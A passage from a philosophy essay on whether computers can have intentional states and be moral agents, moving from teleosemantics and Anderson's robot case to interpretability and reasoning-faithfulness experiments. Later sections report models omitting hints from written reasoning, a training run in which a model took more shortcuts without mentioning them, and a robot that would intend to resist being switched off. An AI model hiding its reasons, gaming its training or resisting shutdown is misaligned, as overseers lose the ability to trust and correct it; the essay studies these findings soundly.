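Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend teleosemantics, the theory that what a state is about depends on what evolution selected it to do. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept the animal's ancestors alive. Similarly, a state in a frog's brain may be about food even when an inedible pellet sets it off, because such states helped earlier frogs catch flies.

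A computer has no ancestors of this kind. Its designers' purposes could take the place of evolution, but then its states might only have derivative intentionality, borrowed from the designers. Gudmunsen thinks that if teleosemantics is the only correct theory, artificial systems probably don't have intentional states. This may concede too much, because training a language model strengthens the settings that lead to better answers and weakens others, which is at least similar to selection. A defender of the theory would have to explain why evolution can give frogs intentional states but training can't give them to a model. Gudmunsen himself hopes for programs that evolve in artificial environments, which would have a fairly literal history of selection.

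Gudmunsen also suggests that teleosemantics is a kind of functionalism, but one in which a state's function is what it is for, which depends on the past. Two systems could therefore have states with identical inner roles without having the same beliefs. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him that walked home and greeted his friends. On a strict version of teleosemantics, the copy would have no beliefs about them, because evolution didn't select its states for anything. Many people find this hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt that beliefs depend so much on history.

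On the strictest biological view, only living brains can have beliefs, so no computer has any. This view is open to the charge of chauvinism that Block avoids. If his Martians turned out to have no neurons, we would hardly conclude that they had never believed anything they told us.

Searle's view is more moderate. Although he denied that a program could be enough for thought, he believed people could build a thinking machine if they duplicated the brain's causal powers, perhaps with a different chemistry. He therefore has to explain which powers of the brain matter, if they aren't the ones that connect perception, belief and action.

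### Companies and their members

A company has no brain, yet we say that it expects a shortage and plans to raise its prices. Social scientists need to ascribe beliefs and goals to firms and states to explain what they do, and List takes this as provisional evidence that the beliefs and goals are real, as he does with machines. He even suggests that group agents are AI systems with social hardware.

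List thinks well-organised companies can be moral agents, since they can judge what is permissible and act on that judgment. Many have compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with moral reasons. He sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't also respond to such challenges.

But companies consist of people who already understand moral reasons. Gudmunsen imagines a union that protects workers who aren't members, because it would be wrong to favour members when there is no moral difference between the two groups. The union can respond to this reason only because some of its members recognise it and raise it. A union of psychopaths couldn't respond to it in the same way, and a computer has no members to notice moral reasons for it.

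List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole can respond to moral reasons, by whatever mechanism, and that a machine would need a different one. He doesn't claim that any machine has one. His reply defends the possibility of moral machines, but it also means that companies give little evidence for it. Even for ordinary beliefs, companies are weak evidence that causal roles alone can make a state about something. A mining company's forecast is about copper partly because its analysts know what copper is. Like the little people who fill the body in Block's example, the analysts have minds of their own.

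A machine could instead rely on the moral understanding behind people's past decisions. Gudmunsen describes a Moral Decision Machine, which has records of human moral decisions in almost every kind of situation. In a hostage negotiation, it would find a past case that matched in every relevant respect and do what the human negotiator did. He thinks the machine would respond adequately to moral reasons, because it would react to the same facts as the negotiator did. But he thinks it wouldn't be responsible, because it relies on other people's judgment.

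This machine resembles Block's lookup machine, with actions in place of sentences. Gudmunsen says elsewhere that a moral agent needs intentional states that represent moral reasons, yet he grants that this machine might be unable to identify or understand such reasons. Even if the negotiator kept the kidnapper talking to save the hostage, the machine would keep him talking because it has a record of her doing so.

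### Robby and Sally

Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, argues that a robot could meet every functional condition for belief and still not have definite beliefs. In his example, John owns a robot, Robby, that isn't conscious, and sends it to a planet to mine a medicinal compound, C1. When the market for C1 collapses, John moves Robby to another planet, where its distorted sensors happen to indicate C1 exactly when the ground contains an industrial solvent, C2. He installs a cheap translation device between Robby's language system and its voice, and another behind its microphones. Everyone now hears Robby say that it loves mining C2, although its language system produces a sentence about C1.

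It is unclear whether Robby wants C1 or C2. If the translators are parts of Robby, Robby wants C2 and says so. If they are separate devices, Robby wants C1 and John is tricking it. Anderson calls this the composition problem and argues that the functional facts can't solve it.

Anderson then tells a similar story about Sally, a neighbour whom he kidnaps and takes to another planet. She believes she is growing flowers but is mining C2 for him, and he puts the same translators in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that they give her a genuine desire to mine C2. If she found out, she would be right to say he had wronged her. Anderson thinks we can tell what Sally wants because her thoughts matter to her and she matters to us. He concludes that what an agent's states are about depends on whatever makes it a moral patient, which he takes to be consciousness. If he is right, only moral patients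 have beliefs, and Powers is wrong to think that a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

A functionalist could reply that Robby's inner organisation does favour one answer, because its language system still produces the sentence that it wants C1 in order to provide the world with a medicine. If that sentence plays the role of a desire, Robby should stop digging when it learns that it is collecting solvent, just as Sally would stop if she learned the truth. If nothing it learned could make it stop, we would have less reason to think it had a definite desire for C1. Anderson's argument is more persuasive against the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's view that behaviour determines a creature's intentional states, because Robby's outward behaviour fits C2.

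Anderson adds that even if Robby has genuine intentions, they may carry little moral weight. John supports a family of 25, who will lose their home if he doesn't install the translators, so he would have good reason to treat Robby more like a thermostat than a person. This is plausible, but it concerns what John owes Robby. If Robby had buried another miner alive, her family would care a great deal whether it meant to, even if Robby could never be a victim.

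### Thresholds for a machine's own ethics

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes functional conditions for an AI system to have moral views of its own. The system would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do right because of them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. It wouldn't have to be conscious. Lu leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires more.

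Lu supports these conditions by comparing two game-playing programs. When Deep Blue won at chess, observers credited its brute-force search and the rules people had given it for evaluating positions. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its successors found new strategies through learning, which professional players began to study. People then found it natural to say that the program had insight into the game. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a machine with its own ethics once rules from outside no longer best explain its moral behaviour.

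AlphaGo discovered new ways to win, but its designers gave it the goal of winning. Moral reasoning is partly about what to aim for, so new strategies in Go are weak evidence that a machine could reason morally. Lu also says that what matters is which tasks a system can perform, not the process it uses, but then objects to the process language models use, because they merely predict the next token. If only performance mattered, a program that looked up its answers in a long enough list of moral arguments might pass as a moral reasoner. It would be more consistent to require the right inner organisation.

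### What is left of the thesis

The thesis is that functional capacities don't make a computer a moral agent unless its own intentional states cause what it does. How much this demands depends on what intentional states are:

| Theory | Are capacities enough for intentional states? | What the thesis still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Yes, if ascribing beliefs and desires explains the behaviour well enough | Behaviour that supports ascribing moral reasons, and beliefs about beliefs before the computer can deserve blame |
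| Inner roles, including maps | No, because a lookup machine could have the same capacities | States with the right causes and effects, including states that represent moral reasons |
| Teleosemantics | No | Inner states with the right history of selection |
| Biological views | No | A living brain or, for Searle, something with the same causal powers |
| Anderson's theory | No | The properties that make something a moral patient |

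The thesis is weakest if Dennett is right, because a computer with rich enough capacities would then automatically have beliefs and desires. But Block's machine is a bigger problem for his theory than for the others. If functionalism about inner roles is true, Powers can no longer contrast function with intentionality. He can still contrast a computer's behaviour with the states that produce it, which is enough for his case against Floridi and Sanders. But he would have to accept that a computer with the right inner organisation has real intentions of its own and needs nothing more to have them.

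## What could show that a machine acts on intentional states

Even if philosophers agreed on what an intention is, we would still have to find out whether the computer that killed Jones had one. Several writers think nobody could find this out. If they are right, we can never apply Powers's condition for moral agency.

### The objection from other minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who requires intentional states for moral agency assumes "some sort of privileged access" to them, as if we could see into the agent's mind like God or feel its thoughts from within. They grant that this is possible in theory, but because nobody can count on it in practice, they call intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition" of moral agency.

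Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses the same point against Johnson. We can't read a neighbour's intentions off her brain, so we have to go by what she says and does. If a moral agent must have inner states that we can verify, human beings don't qualify either, and a theory that excludes all human beings from moral agency is a bad theory. Tollon therefore prefers criteria that anyone can observe. *Do others mind?*, which makes the same argument, predicts that we may one day face moral situations in which a machine is responsible and no human being is.

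But Johnson requires that a moral agent have inner states, not that we be able to verify them. Tollon also sets a very high standard of verification when he objects that we can't prove "with certainty" that other people have such states. A jury can reasonably conclude, without certainty, that a man meant to kill his wife if he bought poison a week before she died and looked up the fatal dose.

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, thinks that even juries judge by appearances. In his view, jurors can't know whether a criminal acted freely, so they reconstruct the crime and imagine themselves in the positions of the criminal and the victim. We treat dogs as if they had wills of their own, and he expects us to treat humanoid robots the same way. He calls the agency and responsibility we ascribe on the basis of appearances "virtual", and thinks they are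 enough for moral life.

Coeckelbergh adds that some reconstructions are more adequate than others. One reconstruction seems more adequate than another only if it comes closer to what happened, including what the criminal had in mind. A court wants to know whether a poisoner had read the label, for example, because that helps to show what he knew. Coeckelbergh also says that virtual responsibility should bring only virtual blame, even for human beings, but virtual blame seems too little for a poisoner.

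Danaher makes a more careful argument about moral patients in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*. He argues that we can't have a duty to treat beings according to a property we can't detect, so if feelings matter morally, behaviour must be good enough evidence of them. He would treat a philosophical zombie exactly like an ordinary person. If someone told him it was a confirmed zombie, he would answer that nobody could have evidence strong enough to outweigh its behaviour.

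One could extend this argument to moral agents and still look inside them. Danaher counts everything an outsider can observe as "behaviour", including the workings of the brain, so the activity inside a computer should count too. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critical paper, finds the theory strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation. What we find inside a thing can change which explanation is best. A child may think her doll cries because the fall hurt it, but a tilt switch and a loudspeaker found inside the doll would explain the crying better.

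### What agency is and how we detect it

Himma, whom Gudmunsen quotes, distinguishes what moral agency requires from what we need to recognise it. If it requires consciousness and we can't detect consciousness, we can't reliably tell which beings are moral agents, but that doesn't show that consciousness isn't required. A virus caused measles in 1850 even though no doctor could detect it then. Similarly, being unable to detect intentional states wouldn't show that moral agency doesn't require them.

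Gudmunsen thinks this reply fails if nobody could ever detect the property. He imagines a planet where half of the water-like liquid is H₂O and half is another substance, XYZ, and nobody could find out which is which. People there call both liquids water. It would be odd to say they are wrong half the time, since their word seems to cover both. He argues that if we can never know whether non-humans are conscious, our concept of a moral agent can't require them to be conscious.

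Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans because we have good grounds for thinking that other people are conscious, starting with their similarity to us. Someone might object that *Star Trek* viewers also assume that Worf, an alien officer, deserves praise and blame. Gudmunsen answers that Worf is literally a human being with facial prosthetics. Viewers are much less sure that the series' sentient gas deserves praise or blame.

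Intentional states are easier to investigate than consciousness. On most theories, whether a state is a belief depends on the system's history, its structure or what it is made of, all of which people can study. For example, a company can record how it trained a model and copy every number in it. Most theories also don't require a belief to feel like anything, so investigators don't need to detect a hidden feeling. Gudmunsen therefore drops consciousness as a condition of moral agency but keeps intentional states.

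Two people with complete records of the same robot could still disagree about whether it believes anything. One of them may think that only living brains have beliefs, so she would conclude that the robot has none as soon as she learned that it runs on silicon chips. No experiment on the robot would settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what a belief is. Once they adopt a theory of belief, they know what evidence to look for.

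### Powers's challenge and the brain scan

Tollon and Powers both start from the fact that we learn other people's reasons only from their words and other outward signs. Tollon concludes that we should stop requiring inner states. Powers thinks it is unfair to reject a computer's reasons because we can't inspect them directly, so he concludes instead that we should stop demanding proof of inner states.

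Powers says he can think of no evidence that a computer's inner states are not meaningful to it, but he runs this claim together with another, that these states did not cause the computer to act. Engineers could easily find evidence for the second claim. If they deleted "Jones is to be killed" from the computer's memory, ran it again in front of a dummy, and the weapon still fired, then the stored sentence probably didn't cause the first shot. It is harder to show that a state isn't meaningful to the computer, but there could be evidence for this too. If engineers changed the computer's record of where Jones was, and its aim, route and answers to questions all stayed the same, it would be hard to regard the record as a belief about Jones.

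Without such evidence, a computer would be in the same position as the dishwasher, and the burden of proof still wouldn't shift. Powers mainly wants to show that a computer could be a moral agent, but anyone who says that a particular machine is one needs evidence about that machine. We have some evidence that our neighbours act on intentional states before they do anything, because they are built like us and each of us knows that we act for reasons, but we can't reason this way about a computer.

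Powers also offers a thought experiment that seems to rule out inner evidence. Researchers want to understand why a man is behaving oddly, so they put him in a brain scanner. The images mean something only to the researchers. Powers says that telling the man the images explain his behaviour would be a mistake about explanation, because his reasons are beliefs, desires and plans, not brain states.

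Powers is right that a picture of blood flow is not a reason, but evidence of a reason doesn't have to be the reason itself. A receipt for rat poison isn't a motive, but it can be evidence of one. If a brain scan showed that a man had a seizure just as he knocked over a vase, we would stop asking why he wanted to break it. Powers has little ground to object, since he thinks that reasons depend on and emerge from physical states of the brain. His definition of agency also creates a need for inner evidence, because it requires that an agent's reasons cause what it does, and outward behaviour often fits several reasons equally well.

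A computer's internal states are easier to record and test than a brain's. Powers mentions in a footnote that a scanner only estimates brain activity from the oxygen in the blood. Engineers can record a program's state exactly, change one part of it, and run it again from the same point, but nobody can rerun a person's day with one belief removed. Even with a complete list of the program's numbers, though, engineers still have to work out which of them, if any, amount to a belief.

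### A formal test of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to calculate it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposed a definition that *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined. The idea is that you intend an outcome if you would have no reason to prefer your act if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop if they were sure to grow without it.

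Suppose a robot can drive across a garden to deliver a parcel, or stay where it is. It values the delivery at 10, and driving costs it 2. Driving also ruins the lawn, which the robot knows but doesn't care about. Driving therefore scores 10 − 2 = 8, and staying scores 0. To find out what the robot intends, we hold one outcome fixed at a time and compare the scores again:

| What will happen anyway | Score for driving | Score for staying | Does the robot still have reason to prefer driving? |
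|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| The parcel arrives | 8 | 10 | No |
| The lawn is ruined | 8 | 0 | Yes |

Suppose a robot ruins a lawn by driving across it to deliver a parcel. The robot intends the delivery, because it would stay put if the parcel were going to arrive anyway. Ruining the lawn is a side effect it doesn't intend, because it would still drive across if the lawn were already ruined. This doesn't make the robot innocent, since lawyers sometimes count the almost certain side effects of what someone wants as "indirect" intent.

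In general, let U(a) be the expected score of the act a, and let U(b | O) be the expected score of an alternative b when the outcomes O turn out as they would have after a. The agent intends O if U(a) ≤ U(b | O) for some alternative b, provided that no smaller part of O would be enough. Without that last condition, the ruined lawn would count as intended, because if the delivery and the ruined lawn were both certain, staying would score 10 and the robot would have no reason to drive. The condition excludes the lawn because a certain delivery is enough to remove that reason.

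Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed that checking one outcome at a time gives the wrong result when an agent has several reasons to act. Suppose the robot carries two parcels worth 6 each, so that driving scores 12 − 2 = 10. If one parcel were going to arrive anyway, staying would score 6, and the robot would still drive to deliver the other. The simple test would imply that it intended neither delivery. If both parcels were going to arrive anyway, staying would score 12, so the robot would stay. The full definition considers the two deliveries as a set, so it counts both as intended.

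The test also applies to means. Suppose the robot has one parcel again but must first unlatch a gate, which takes 1 off its score. Unlatching the gate and driving scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If the gate were going to be open anyway, the robot could drive without unlatching it and score 8, so it intends to open the gate. Ward and colleagues point out that a robot sent to fetch coffee would, in the same sense, intend to resist anyone who tried to switch it off before it got the coffee.

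The result can depend on which alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents. "Why did you take a job?" and "Why did you take that job?" are different questions, and the man may well give different answers, so this isn't a serious weakness, unlike the choice of what to record about a drug pump.

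Halpern also discusses Davidson's climber, whose hands go weak at the thought of letting go of the rope. He argues that the climber didn't let go intentionally, because by then the climber had no alternative. That seems right, but we can't use the formula to determine when an agent has run out of alternatives. Whoever builds the model has to decide whether the frightened climber could still hold on, and this is a large part of what we wanted to know.

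For Powers, a bigger limitation is that the calculation starts from the robot's beliefs and values. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision caused that outcome in its own model of the world. Powers needs an earlier causal step, from a belief or desire to the decision. An engineer can write the number 10 next to the word "delivery" without giving the robot a desire to deliver anything. We can therefore use the test to work out which outcomes an agent intends if it has beliefs and values, but not whether a machine has any.

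### Testing a machine from the outside

Ward and colleagues also propose a version of their definition of intention that doesn't require knowing what an agent values. An experimenter makes an outcome certain and watches whether the agent changes its behavior. They prove that this test agrees with the original definition if the agent always does what is best for its goals, whatever the experimenter changes, and switches behavior only when it gains by switching.

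Their best example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It got the coin reliably, and anyone watching would have said it was trying to. But when the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level as before, so it hadn't been going there for the coin. A program they trained with coins in many different places did change its route.

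This is a good answer to Powers's claim that he can think of no evidence against a machine's having a particular reason. Good evidence can come from outside the machine, as long as someone changes the situation and doesn't merely watch. It helps show what the program's behaviour depends on, but not whether the second program represented the coin or simply turned towards a patch of yellow.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4 by changing the wording of prompts. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added to the same message that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. Under their test, this change meant that GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him an ambulance.

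In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting if the user said "apple", and stopped once the user said "banana". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". GPT-4's answers clearly depended on whether it had achieved the goal. But the researchers had just given it that goal, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had a reason of its own.

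The test fails on their last example, as they point out. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Halpern's definition requires changing one outcome while keeping everything else the same, which is harder to do in a conversation than in a calculation.

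Even a perfect experiment of this kind would classify too many systems as having intentions. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room is cold and leaves it off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so by the behavioural test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Block's lookup machine could also pass if its programmers had written suitable lines for every change of circumstances. Researchers would have to examine the internal workings of these systems to distinguish them from one that acts on a belief.

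### Changing a state inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have done something close to deleting "Jones is to be killed" and running the computer again. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

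The researchers found that activity they had linked to the word "rabbit" was present before the model wrote any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, even though it writes one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

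Because the researchers changed the activity as well as finding it, the experiment is good evidence that the model represented a word it hadn't yet written and that this representation helped to cause what it wrote. If they had only found the activity, it might have been a by-product, like the heat from a chip. The representation also seems to have caused the writing in the right way. When the researchers inserted "green", the model wrote a sensible line that led up to the word instead of producing it immediately. In this respect the state worked more like a plan than like the fear that weakened the climber's hands.

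The plan was about a word, however, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model cared about finishing the couplet or would have given up the rhyme for a better reason. The model got its aim from the prompt and its habit of following prompts from training. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it couldn't yet serve as a general test.

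### Asking a model about its own states

Neuroscientists learn which patterns of brain activity accompany pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel. Danaher uses this to argue that outward behaviour comes first even in brain science. Asking works less well with language models, because they learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts.

The same team found a clear case of this when they asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they produced 95. When the team asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The answer was correct, and some state inside the model had caused it, but the explanation described a different process. This shows that we can't find out which states caused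 a model's answer simply by asking it. It doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, because people also give wrong accounts of how they do things.

Another Anthropic paper, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), deals with this problem by putting a state into a model and then asking about it, so the researchers already know the right answer. They record the activity that a concept produces, for example by comparing the model's activity on text in capital letters with its activity on ordinary text. They then add that activity to the model during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought.

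Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the researchers injected it at the right strength and in the right place. Sometimes it reported detecting something before the concept had affected anything else it wrote, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text. This suggests that the model can sometimes detect one of its own representations, but it doesn't show that such representations cause its other actions. Powers also doesn't require an agent to be able to report its states, since dogs act on beliefs they can't report.

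Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing whether a state was the model's own. After a sentence about a crooked painting, the researchers inserted the unrelated word "bread" as the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually apologised and called the word an accident. If they had also inserted activity for "bread" at an earlier point, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation.

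So the model seems to compare its output with its own earlier activity, roughly as a person might tell a slip of the tongue from a remark she intended. This is evidence that the model can distinguish its own output from output that someone forced on it. But the researchers could also get it to accept forced output as its own by planting the earlier state. A man might likewise accept a wish that a hypnotist gave him and explain why he had always had it. Claiming a state as one's own is therefore not enough to make it one's own reason.

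### Whether written reasoning gives the real reason

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like what Powers wants, since the text often contains goals, beliefs about the situation and a decision. If the reasoning caused the answer, we might be able to read the model's reasons directly.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question twice, once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model's answer changed to the hinted one, they checked whether the hint appeared in its reasoning. It did in only 25% of such cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39% for DeepSeek R1.

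The researchers asked the same question with and without the hint, which gave them good evidence that the hint influenced the answer. The written reasoning often omitted that influence. This counts against treating the reasoning as a complete record of what caused an answer, but it doesn't show that the text had no effect or that the models lacked reasons. An official who awards a contract to his cousin may not mention the relationship in his report, but he still has a reason for his choice.

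Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. In October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

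The figures show that a penalty can make the model's written reasons stop matching its behaviour. They don't show that the model intended to hide anything, because this kind of training could make a system mention shortcuts less often even if it represented nothing about who was reading. Halpern's test suggests a way to investigate. If the model intended to avoid detection, it should have less reason to leave out the shortcuts once it is certain that nobody will read its reasoning. If it still left them out, the omission might be only a habit. Researchers would also have to make sure the model believed that nobody would read its reasoning, which is difficult when the reliability of its writing is in doubt.

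### When a reason would be the machine's own

None of these experiments provides much evidence about whether a model's reasons are its own, but researchers could use the same methods to investigate that question. Suppose the delivery robot sees a child lying on the lawn, stops, and says that it doesn't want to hurt her. Its words, like the chatbot's apology, are weak evidence. Researchers could look for a state that seems to represent the child and alter it so that the robot takes her for a sack of leaves. If the robot then drove on, they would have evidence that the original state had caused the robot to stop.

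They could then find out what else the state affects. If the robot represents the child as someone it could hurt, the same state should also lead it to call her parents, take a longer route, and explain correctly why the parcel was late. The robot should also respond to new information. If it learned that the child was a doll, it should drive on, and if it learned that the parcel contained medicine for her, it should look for another way to deliver it. It wouldn't matter that developers had given the robot its concern for children, as long as that concern worked together with its other beliefs and desires.

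This would be strong evidence that the robot had stopped for a reason of its own, if beliefs depend on their causes and effects. It would not persuade someone who thinks that only living brains have beliefs. If altering the state changed only the steering, the state would be more like the bent metal strip in a thermostat than a belief.
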